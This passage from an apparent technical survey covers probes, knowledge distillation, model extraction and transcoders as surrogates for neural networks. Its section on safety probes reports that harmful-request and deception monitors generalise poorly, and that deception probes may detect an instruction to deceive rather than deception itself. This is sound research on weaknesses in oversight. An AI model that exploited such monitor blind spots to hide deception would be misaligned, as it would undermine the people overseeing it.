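A linear probe can make the opposite error and miss a variable that the network does store, because networks compute nonlinearly and may not store their variables in a form that a linear function can read. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The networks were over 99% accurate, but linear maps found the algorithm's variables much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones. Nonlinear maps found them almost perfectly in every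 layer. The third layer may store the variables nonlinearly, or the nonlinear map may have computed them itself, and interchange-intervention accuracy can't distinguish these explanations.

Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss variables that the network uses, while an unrestricted map can find variables in any network, and they know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

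When a linear probe succeeds, that is stronger evidence that the network represents the variable than when a nonlinear one does, as long as the linear probe also does better on the trained network than on random ones and still works on new words or names. A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the network lacks the variable. If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the researcher can at least train the same kind of nonlinear probe on a random network, keeping anything it might memorize from appearing in both the training and test inputs.

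### Probes for deception and harmful requests

Developers want to use probes as safety monitors that read a model's activations and raise an alarm when the model is lying or a user asks for something dangerous. Such a probe has to work in situations its designers collected no data on, so the usual test on held-out examples from the same dataset is too easy.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) tests probes that detect harmful requests. Each probe learned from one dataset of harmful requests, and the researchers then tried it on other datasets. Dolly contains harmless requests, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones. The table gives the share of requests that each probe classified correctly:

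| Model | Harmful requests used for training | Same dataset | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8% | 90.6% | 7.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |

The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions was almost perfect on its own dataset but missed more than 92% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It also raised false alarms on 9.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, so at its original threshold it flagged those harmless requests more often than the harmful ones in HarmBench. This means the problem was not simply that the threshold was too high for the new data, and lowering it would have produced more false alarms as well.

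*False Sense of Security* suggests that such probes pick up superficial patterns in a dataset's wording. It proposes comparing them with classifiers that only count short word sequences. A probe that really detects harmfulness should do much better than these classifiers, for the same reason that a sentiment probe should do better on a trained network than on a random one.

Results for deception probes are more mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of conversations. The model's answer was exactly the same in both conversations, but the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) made it honest in one and deceptive in the other. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a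 perfect ranking scores 1.

On held-out examples of the same kind, three of the five probes scored 1.000 and the worst scored 0.948. On two new datasets combined, the best score was 0.722, but results differed greatly between the two. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best of them scored only 0.706 on Roleplaying.

The paper's explanation is that in AI Liar, as in the training data, only the context determines whether an answer is deceptive, while in Roleplaying the content of the answer does. If so, the probes may have learned to detect that the model had been instructed to deceive, rather than deception itself. The two always occurred together in the training data, so the probes could not have learned the difference from it, and testing them on a held-out set built the same way couldn't show which one they detect.

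A similar probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did well on Roleplaying, scoring 0.964 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* suggests that model size may explain the difference, since earlier work found that larger models represent truth in a more clearly linear way. But different research groups built the two probes, so other things may have differed too. A larger model did not help with harmful requests. The probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma missed more of HarmBench and AdvBench than the probe on the 4-billion-parameter version with the same training data, and it raised more false alarms.

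## How closely do distilled students and extracted copies match the original?

A surrogate can also be another neural network. In knowledge distillation, engineers train a student network to imitate a teacher network, usually because a smaller model costs less to run. In model extraction, someone who can only query a model trains a copy on its outputs. Anyone with the student or copy can read its weights, probe its activations and experiment on it, then claim that the original works the same way. Unlike a 31-node tree, such a surrogate is large enough both to match the original closely and to memorize its outputs.

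### Training on a teacher's probabilities

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits $z$ by a temperature $\tau$:

$$\sigma_j(z/\tau)=\frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives "cat", "dog" and "truck" logits of 5, 2 and 0 for a photograph. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 4, they are 57%, 27% and 16%. The ranking stays the same, but the student gets a much stronger signal that the photograph looks more like a dog than a truck.

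The usual loss, which Stanton and colleagues also use, combines two penalties:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{teacher}}=-\tau^2\sum_j\sigma_j(z_t/\tau)\,\log\sigma_j(z_s/\tau)$$

Here $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the teacher's and the student's logits. $\mathcal L_{\text{labels}}$ penalises the student for giving the true label a low probability, and $\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}}$ is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the second penalty from shrinking as the temperature rises. A student meant to explain its teacher should be trained with $\alpha=0$, because training on the true labels makes it less likely to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Stanton and colleagues used $\alpha=0$ in their main experiments.

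The teacher's full probabilities are called soft labels. Some students are trained only on hard labels, which are the teacher's top answers or the text it generates. Outsiders can often get only hard labels from commercial models.

### A student that could match its teacher but doesn't

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case. They trained a teacher, the small network LeNet-5, on only 200 images of handwritten digits, so it was right about 85% of the time. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's answers to 60,000 digit images and up to about 700,000 images from a related dataset. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it must have copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

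The same procedure worked much less well for ResNet-56, a larger network, on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100. Student and teacher again had the same architecture, so the teacher's weights would have given the student perfect agreement. But agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the fit set. Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps with another architecture, a larger image dataset and film reviews. In a related experiment, giving the student more capacity barely helped.

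They considered two explanations. The first was that the fit set may not single out the teacher's function, because many networks could give the same answers on those images and different answers elsewhere. If so, more varied images should help. They tested this with a teacher that averaged the predictions of five ResNet-56 networks. Ordinary crops and flips gave a test agreement of 84.5% at a temperature of 4, and the best alternative, which blended pairs of images, gave 86%.

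The other explanation is that training fails to make the student match the teacher even on the fit set. A ResNet-56 student with 50,000 synthetic images in its fit set matched its teacher on only 95% of that set. When the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, agreement on those images fell to 60%. A smaller student, ResNet-20, matched a teacher of the same architecture on 79.0% of its fit set after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000.

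In the ResNet-20 experiments, agreement between student and teacher was 79.0% on the fit set and about 77% on test images, a fidelity gap of about two points. A student that had memorized its teacher's answers would have matched them almost perfectly on the fit set, so this student was underfitting. Low fidelity therefore doesn't by itself prove memorization.

Another test confirmed that a matching student existed but training didn't find it. The researchers started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Training still ended in a poor match when 25% of the mixture came from the teacher, but agreement jumped to nearly 100% at 37.5%. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference to test agreement.

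Stanton and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimization, but one of their results looks more like overfitting. When the training images were only cropped and flipped, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the fit set, yet the best held-out agreement with the five-network teacher was 84.5%, about 15 points lower. Altering the images more heavily lowered agreement on the fit set and sometimes raised it on test images. Fit-set agreement is therefore a poor way to choose between two students, but it is needed to tell whether a bad student has overfit or underfit.

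### Why the teacher's training data make a poor fit set

Engineers often distil a teacher on its own training data. To see how this affects fidelity, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained teachers on one half. They then distilled students without using true labels, some on the same half, some on the other half and some on both.

Students trained on the teacher's own training images were more accurate than students trained on new images, but agreed with the teacher less on test images. This is probably because the teacher's answers are unusually accurate on images it has already fitted, so they give the student nearly correct labels but little information about how the teacher errs on new images. Students trained on both sets of images had both advantages.

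The differences were modest, and even the best agreement was only about 85%, so reusing data wasn't the main cause of low fidelity. Fresh inputs are still better for describing the teacher, but reused data may produce a more accurate student.

### Beating the teacher means departing from it

A student that gave the teacher's answer to every test question would have exactly the teacher's accuracy. More precisely, the student's advantage is

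$$\text{acc}_s-\text{acc}_t=\Pr[\text{only the student is right}]-\Pr[\text{only the teacher is right}]\le\Pr[s\ne t]$$

A student that is five points more accurate than its teacher must therefore disagree with it on at least 5% of inputs.

A distilled student can differ greatly from its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained on a huge image collection, adapted only their final layer to smaller datasets, and used them as teachers. On a dataset of car models, the teacher classified 55.0% of images correctly and its student 73.8%. The student recognizes cars better, but it must have disagreed with the teacher on at least 18.8% of the images, which makes it a bad model for explaining the teacher.

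For models that output numbers, *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) separates the student's error into the teacher's error and the effects of imperfect imitation. If $t_0$ is the true value, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E[(t_0-s)^2]=\mathbb E[(t_0-t)^2]+\mathbb E[(t-s)^2]+2\,\mathbb E[(t_0-t)(t-s)]$$

If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, $s=t$ and only the teacher's error remains. The student can beat the teacher only if the last term is negative enough to outweigh the middle one. For that, its predictions have to differ from the teacher's in the direction of the truth, because differences in random directions only add error.

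This doesn't mean that poor imitation is generally good for accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied how much of the teacher's training data a student received, and compared distillation with ordinary training on the same images and their true labels. On CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from distillation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 9.8 |
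| 10% | 35.4% | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 2.1 |

Across datasets and sizes, the gain from distillation was larger when it increased the student's agreement with its teacher more, although agreement never reached 100%. Softening the true labels without a teacher gained at most 0.6 points here, so the benefit came from the information in the teacher's probabilities.

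Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the 2021 conclusion and argue that most of the gain comes with closer imitation. The two findings are compatible, because a student with a tenth of the data can learn much from its teacher, whereas one with the same data and architecture gains little by copying and can improve by avoiding some of the teacher's errors.

### Better answers without the teacher's reasoning

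Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 sets of tasks. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's average mathematics score by 10.4% and the largest Qwen student's by 0.2%.

Better performance didn't reliably mean closer agreement. On most of the mathematical and commonsense tasks, the correlation between the two was too weak to distinguish from chance. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the correlation was −0.63. Agreement on final answers reached 94.5% there, but on easy problems two models can agree just because both are right.

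The researchers also compared the written reasoning using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Distillation brought students' reasoning closer to the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did. But this similarity had almost no correlation with performance (0.01 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems).

BLEU is a crude measure of reasoning because it gives a lower score to the same argument in different words and a high score to a copied solution with one wrong number. Ramesh and colleagues found that a score based on meaning ranked students almost identically, though it would also miss a single wrong step. Their results support only the conclusion that a student's benchmark score doesn't show whether its answers or explanations resemble the teacher's.

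The teacher still mattered, since adding heavy noise to its logits reduced one small student's accuracy in mathematics from 55.9% to 5.9%.

### Students that memorize the teacher's outputs

A translation experiment is a clear case of a surrogate memorizing the data it was fit to. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on larger teachers' translations for five language pairs. They then cut off the end of each source sentence, leaving at most 75%, and checked whether a model still produced the full translation from its training data. A model that does so must be recalling the ending, since the source no longer contains it.

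Of the cases the researchers found in students, 59% reproduced the teacher's translations rather than those in the original corpus. In one case, the source sentence was about the electrical industry in the Dominican Republic and ended with the website name AmarillasLatinas.net. When the researchers removed the ending, the student still added the website, but the teacher did not. Anyone using the student to explain the teacher would conclude that the teacher associates this topic with that website. The student's association came from one sentence in the fit set, and a single query to the teacher would have disproved that conclusion.

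The students also inherited memorization. They saw the original translations only where the teacher reproduced them, which was 18.4% of the corpus on average. Yet they showed this kind of memorization from the original corpus 57% more often than same-sized baseline models trained on it directly. They also got stuck repeating phrases 31% more often than the baselines, though this varied widely between language pairs.

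However, the students' translations were better than the teachers' on badly translated parts of the corpus. A student can therefore exaggerate some of its teacher's faults and hide others.

### Memorization that students fail to inherit

The result was different for language models. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They also trained two 1.4-billion-parameter models on the same passages, a student that learned from the teacher's soft labels and a baseline that learned from the text alone. They counted a passage as memorized if a model could reproduce its second 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly when given the first 50.

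The teacher had memorized 3,327 passages, the baseline about 1,700 and the student 706. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized but the baseline had not, the student reproduced only 18.

Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Ordinary training pushes a model to assign high probability to the exact next token, even where a small model has no good basis for predicting it. Soft labels let the student stay uncertain when it can't match the teacher's confidence. In a second experiment, a student trained on text generated by the teacher reproduced 50 of the teacher-only passages. If the teacher outputs a memorized passage, the student trains on it like any other text.

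An audit of the first student would miss most of what the teacher memorized, because the student reproduced only 694 of the teacher's 3,327 memorized passages, or 21%. The baseline, which never saw the teacher's outputs, reproduced 1,372 of the same passages, about twice as many.

It isn't clear why the translation students memorized more than their baselines while the language-model students memorized less. Hard labels can't be the whole reason, because the language-model student trained on generated text also memorized less than half as much as its baseline. The two experiments also differ in task, training and definition of memorization.

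### Recovering what the student never saw

The language-model students had the original passages in their training data, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, avoided this problem by assigning labels at random, which left the teacher no rule to learn, so it could only memorize. They then trained students on the teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and tested them on the rest. A student trained only on the classes could do no better than chance on those, but students trained on soft labels often did much better.

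A linear teacher with two classes shows how this is possible. Suppose it has 1,600 weights and has memorized random labels for 2,000 examples. Each logit gives one linear equation in the weights, so 1,600 logits are generally enough to solve for all of them. A student trained on the logits for 80% of the examples therefore has just enough information to reconstruct the teacher and reproduce the labels it memorized for the other 400. In experiments, students passed 99% accuracy on the held-out examples at almost exactly this fraction.

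Larger student networks can either memorize the soft labels they are trained on or recover the teacher's function. Some students with one hidden layer memorized the labels they had seen and did only moderately well on the rest. Once students had enough examples to recover the function, their accuracy jumped abruptly to 100% on both seen and unseen labels.

In a test with GPT-2, an early language model, a teacher learned random classes for 6,000 sequences of numbers. A student that saw 80% of the sequences correctly classified about 99.5% of those and 65.2% of the rest, where guessing would score 0.1%. That student had partly reconstructed the teacher and partly memorized its answers.

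Students can also learn a rule that the teacher lacks. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. They showed it 30% of all possible sums and stopped training when it had memorized these but could not yet add in general. With soft labels at a temperature of 10, students reproduced the teacher, including its failure on new sums. At a temperature of 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, students with enough examples learned to add correctly.

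Anyone who examined the inside of one of those students would find working arithmetic and wrongly attribute it to the teacher. A held-out test can miss this mistake if its sums come from the teacher's training data, because both models answer those correctly. They disagree only on sums that neither has seen, so the test inputs have to be new to both models.

### What counts as extracting a model?

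Copies made by outsiders raise the same questions, but outsiders have less control over the data. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish three goals often lumped together as "stealing" a model: task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence. Task accuracy only requires the copy to do the job as well as the target, while the other two require it to give the same answers as the target, including the wrong ones.

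A copy made to learn about the target needs at least fidelity, meaning that it matches the target's outputs even when they are wrong. In those cases, fidelity conflicts with task accuracy, which is all that a copy made for commercial use needs.

A model can score high on both without copying much from the target. Jagielski and colleagues took a target trained on a billion Instagram images, had it label 1.3 million public images, and trained a copy on those labels. The copy's fidelity was 96.2% by a lenient measure that considers a model's five highest-ranked answers. The same network trained on the images' public labels, without access to the target, scored 95.1%. As with the independent-teacher control, most of the agreement came from learning the same task.

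### Limits on copying through queries

Extracting a functionally equivalent copy can be infeasible even for a small network. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with networks that output zero everywhere except in one tiny region. If each input feature can take 256 values, as a pixel can, a two-layer network 30 units wide can confine that region to one in $256^{10}$ inputs, or about one in $10^{24}$. In the worst case, a copier needs about $10^{24}$ queries to find it. An auditor testing on random held-out inputs would have the same difficulty finding the region, so a copy that always returned zero would appear perfect.

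Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. This means no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false.

They also cite an earlier result on deep networks with random weights. For a broad class of learning methods, including ordinary gradient descent, the number of examples needed to copy such a network grows exponentially with its depth.

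These theorems describe worst cases, and a trained network may be far easier to copy. To see what happens in practice, Jagielski and colleagues trained a target on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and then trained copies on its answers. They gave the copier every advantage, including the target's training images and settings. In some runs, the copy also had the same random starting weights and saw the images in the same order:

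| Test inputs | Fidelity, same random choices | Fidelity, different random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Images altered to fool the target | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| Random pixels | 65.7% | 60.2% |

Even with the same random choices, tiny variations in graphics processors' arithmetic made training produce a different network. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even a copier with the exact training set can't match the original on more than about 93.4% of ordinary images. Since the models were about 90% accurate, much of that agreement would have occurred without any copying.

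The 93.4% ceiling applies to one dataset and one way of training. The LeNet-5 students passed 99%, with thousands of times more images than their teacher had. Comparing copies with each other gives a more general limit. Suppose two training runs on the same fit set produce copies that disagree on 8% of inputs. On each of those inputs, at most one copy can match the target, so their average fidelity can't exceed 96%. An analyst can calculate this limit without further queries to the target. But agreement between copies doesn't establish high fidelity, because two copies that always agree may both be wrong about the target.

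### The same function with different workings

Even a functionally equivalent copy may have different weights from the target. Many networks are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling the weights and bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out doesn't affect the network's answers. Neither does reordering the units in a layer or adding a unit that never affects the output. Jagielski and colleagues therefore call the exact recovery of a network from its answers "fundamentally impossible" for many classes of network.

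These changes are harmless for most explanations, since a rescaled unit still responds to the same inputs. But functionally equivalent networks can also compute their outputs through different steps. The two logical formulas in Sutter and colleagues' experiment always give the same answer, so no number of queries to a network would show which one it computes.

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a functionally equivalent copy would let someone inspect the target's internal representations. That is reasonable if the copy differs only in the scaling and order of its neurons, as it would for the small two-layer networks whose weights they recovered directly. A copy trained on the target's answers is not guaranteed to match it this closely.

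Training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs can make its inner representations more like the teacher's, but it doesn't do so reliably. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured whether student and teacher treat the same pairs of inputs as similar in their last hidden layer. For images, distilled students resembled the teacher more than students trained on true labels did, especially when there was little training data. For language models, distilled students often resembled the teacher less than students trained on true labels did.

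### Measuring copies of language models

Two copies of a language model can give the same correct answer but differ in what they refuse, how they hedge or how they reach it. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) points out that distillation can alter a model's social biases without affecting its standard test scores. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure fidelity to the original separately from benchmark performance.

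One measure of the match is the probability the teacher assigns to the student's text. *ResOPD* (2026) reports this as the average negative log-likelihood per token, where lower values mean higher probability. During training on mathematics, this figure fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 with a new distillation method and to about 0.385 with an older one.

A student that always wrote the teacher's most likely solution would usually get a better score on this measure than the teacher's own varied answers, even though it had lost that variety. The score also covers only what the student writes, so it can't detect behaviour that the teacher has and the student lacks.

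Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, asked instead whether anyone can tell the copy from the original. A judge sees a response, guesses whether it came from the teacher or the student, and is right with some probability. The distinguishing advantage is how far that probability is from one half:

$$\text{Adv}=\big|\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-\tfrac12\big|$$

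Anyone who claims that a copy is indistinguishable from the original has to state the prompts, the number of queries and the kind of judge used, because different prompts, more queries or a better judge might reveal a difference.

Hasan used 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models as teachers and smaller models from the same families as students. The students learned from the teachers' responses to 4,000 prompts, without access to the teachers' probabilities. Hasan then scored how similar in meaning the student's and teacher's responses were on 1,000 held-out prompts, where the maximum is 1. The Qwen student averaged 0.788 before distillation and 0.862 afterwards, while the Llama student went from 0.814 to 0.874. Most of each student's final score was therefore already present before distillation.

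A classifier trained to recognize the Qwen student was right 77.8% of the time before distillation and 59.8% afterwards. For Llama, one classifier's accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing, but another was still right 54.5% of the time. A single classifier's failure to recognize a copy is therefore weak evidence that the copy is indistinguishable from the original.

Hasan also showed a third model, acting as judge, pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the Qwen teacher and one from its student. Among pairs where the order of presentation didn't change its choice, the judge identified the teacher 65.8% of the time before distillation and 58.1% after. Even at the lower rate, a majority vote over about 100 such pairs would pick the teacher 95% of the time if the judge's errors on different prompts were independent.

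The split between training and test prompts may make the students look better than they are. Hasan generated the prompts from templates and split them at random within each category, so variants of the same template can appear in both sets.

For models that act as agents, researchers can compare sequences of actions. In *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), training a model on the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its score for similarity to Claude's tool use from 0.59 to 0.72. Its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell by 0.05. This control makes the result more convincing, because a student that had simply become a better agent would probably have moved closer to both models.

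A distilled student can use the same tools as its teacher in different ways. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32-billion-parameter student, trained on records of Claude's work, on fixing bugs in real software. The student used every type of action that the teacher used, but relied more heavily on a few of them. Its runs shared only about a fifth of the teacher's patterns of tool use, 0.204 when it succeeded and 0.193 when it failed. That difference of 0.01 is little support for the paper's suggestion that closer imitation might improve the student's success rate.

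## Can a replacement for a network's internal layers memorize what the network does not?

A distilled student imitates a whole network and is usually no easier to interpret. Researchers who want to follow a language model's internal steps more often replace parts of it. Most language models are transformers, which keep a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of text. Each layer adds to this vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP, a block of neurons, processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

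In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored a substitute for the MLP called a transcoder. It is wider than the MLP, but only a few of its units, called features, are active on any token. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, give the standard form:

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad T(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determine what each feature responds to, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ determine what it adds to the output. The usual loss combines a penalty for failing to match the MLP with a penalty for active features:

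$$\|T(x)-\text{MLP}(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_i\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i$$

To interpret a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active and gives it a label such as "Texas".

The fit set consists of the MLP's inputs and outputs as the target processes ordinary text, and it is usually far too large to memorize. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) fitted up to 30 million features to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using about 16 billion tokens, or more than 500 tokens per feature. But some inputs, such as a software licence that appears on thousands of web pages, recur so often that a transcoder may benefit from giving them their own features.

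### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstruction of the MLP's output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

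and the loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the MLP's true output, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of the vectors that feature $i$ writes to different layers. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

Replacing every MLP with its reconstruction and leaving attention unchanged gives a replacement model that can run on any text. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model had the same top next-token prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

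The figure can be much higher on easier prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% for a replacement of the smallest Qwen-3 model, on fixed-format prompts for storing and retrieving facts. Yet in that model, switching off the ten features that seemed most responsible for extracting or retrieving a fact had no detectably larger effect than switching off random ones. Either those features didn't matter or many others also contributed, and we can't determine which from the 98.7% figure.

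A replacement can also match the network on the main content but miss detail. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator, the new images kept the composition and style of the originals but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which they correct for one prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record how far each reconstruction is from the true MLP output, and add the difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization factors. If $x_0$ is an MLP's input on that prompt, a corrected per-layer transcoder is

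$$T(x)+\big[\text{MLP}(x_0)-T(x_0)\big]$$

At $x=x_0$ this equals $\text{MLP}(x_0)$ whatever $T$ is, so even a transcoder that always output zero would match perfectly. The local model's agreement with the original on the prompt it was built for is therefore no evidence about the transcoder, just as a LIME surrogate's agreement at the applicant's own details proved little.

The local model and the original can respond differently when their activations are altered. Ameisen and colleagues made the same alterations in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer.

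Researchers can test any surrogate's explanation on the target itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, and the original model answered "Sacramento". More systematically, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in their graphs for 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect they measured in the original model. Most of the claimed connections were therefore informative, although individual ones could still be wrong.

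### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which a transcoder memorizes an input that its target treats like any other. The target computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two units per coordinate:

$$y_i=|x_i|=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each coordinate in the fit set is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the target's own units. Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear again and again. With $p$ making up 5% of the data, the transcoder grew a new feature:

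$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(\gamma\,p\cdot x-b)$$

Olah calls this a datapoint feature. Suppose $\gamma=1$ and $b=2$. When the input is $p$, the product $p\cdot x$ is 3, the feature's activation is 1, and the output is exactly $p$, which is correct. If only one of the three coordinates is active, $p\cdot x$ is at most 1 and the feature stays off. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates also shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

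A transcoder can learn such a feature only if the fit set repeats an input and training penalises active features. Representing $p$ with the target's own units takes three active features, while the datapoint feature does it alone. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature, the datapoint feature therefore reduces it by $2\lambda$ on each copy of $p$, or by an average of $2\lambda r$ per example if $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the fit set. The feature lowers the total loss if this reduction exceeds the loss from the errors it causes elsewhere. Olah varied $r$ and $\lambda$ and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form, as this calculation suggests.

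An ordinary held-out sample may miss the fault. If the analyst sets aside a random part of the data, $p$ also makes up about 5% of the held-out inputs, and the transcoder gets every copy right. The inputs that would expose the feature are near-copies of $p$, which are very rare. If each coordinate is non-zero 10% of the time, the chance that the first three all exceed 0.8 in an input other than $p$ is one in a million. Removing exact copies of $p$ from the test set therefore isn't enough, and the analyst has to create inputs close to $p$.

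For example, if the first coordinate of $p$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the target returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three coordinates. If only the datapoint feature is active, its activation falls to 0.9 and it returns 0.9 for all three, which is wrong for the second and third.

A datapoint feature can be correct, because language models do memorize some passages and a faithful transcoder needs features for those. Finding a feature that responds only to a software licence doesn't show whether the target or the transcoder memorized the licence. To find out, the analyst has to change a few words of the licence and check whether the target responds in the same way as the transcoder.

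### Matching the Jacobian

Olah proposes training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the target does. A layer's Jacobian, $J$, is the matrix of these responses, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{target}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{datapoint}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

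The outputs are the same, but the matrices differ in six entries. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{T}\|_F^2\;\propto\;\mathbb E_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}v-J_{T}v\|^2$$

The left side sums the squared differences between entries, which would be 6 in this example. Computing the full sum for a large layer takes a lot of computation, so Olah estimates it from the two layers' responses to random directions $v$. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared from the toy transcoder, though the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly inaccurate.

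A transcoder can satisfy the new penalty without becoming faithful by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have a large effect on the Jacobian but are barely active, so they add little to an ordinary sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty penalizes them more heavily.

A perfect match may not even be desirable. Language models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts, which is called superposition. If an active concept is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian contains one strong response for that concept and nine weak ones for other things those neurons help to represent. Olah argues that a transcoder shouldn't reproduce the weak responses, but it isn't clear which responses count as weak. Olah presents all of this as preliminary, and the experiments cover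 only a single layer whose true mechanism was known.

### Do real transcoders invent features?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma 3, a language model, at 4 billion parameters. It measures their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are the same apart from scale. Across layers, the similarity was only about 0.3.

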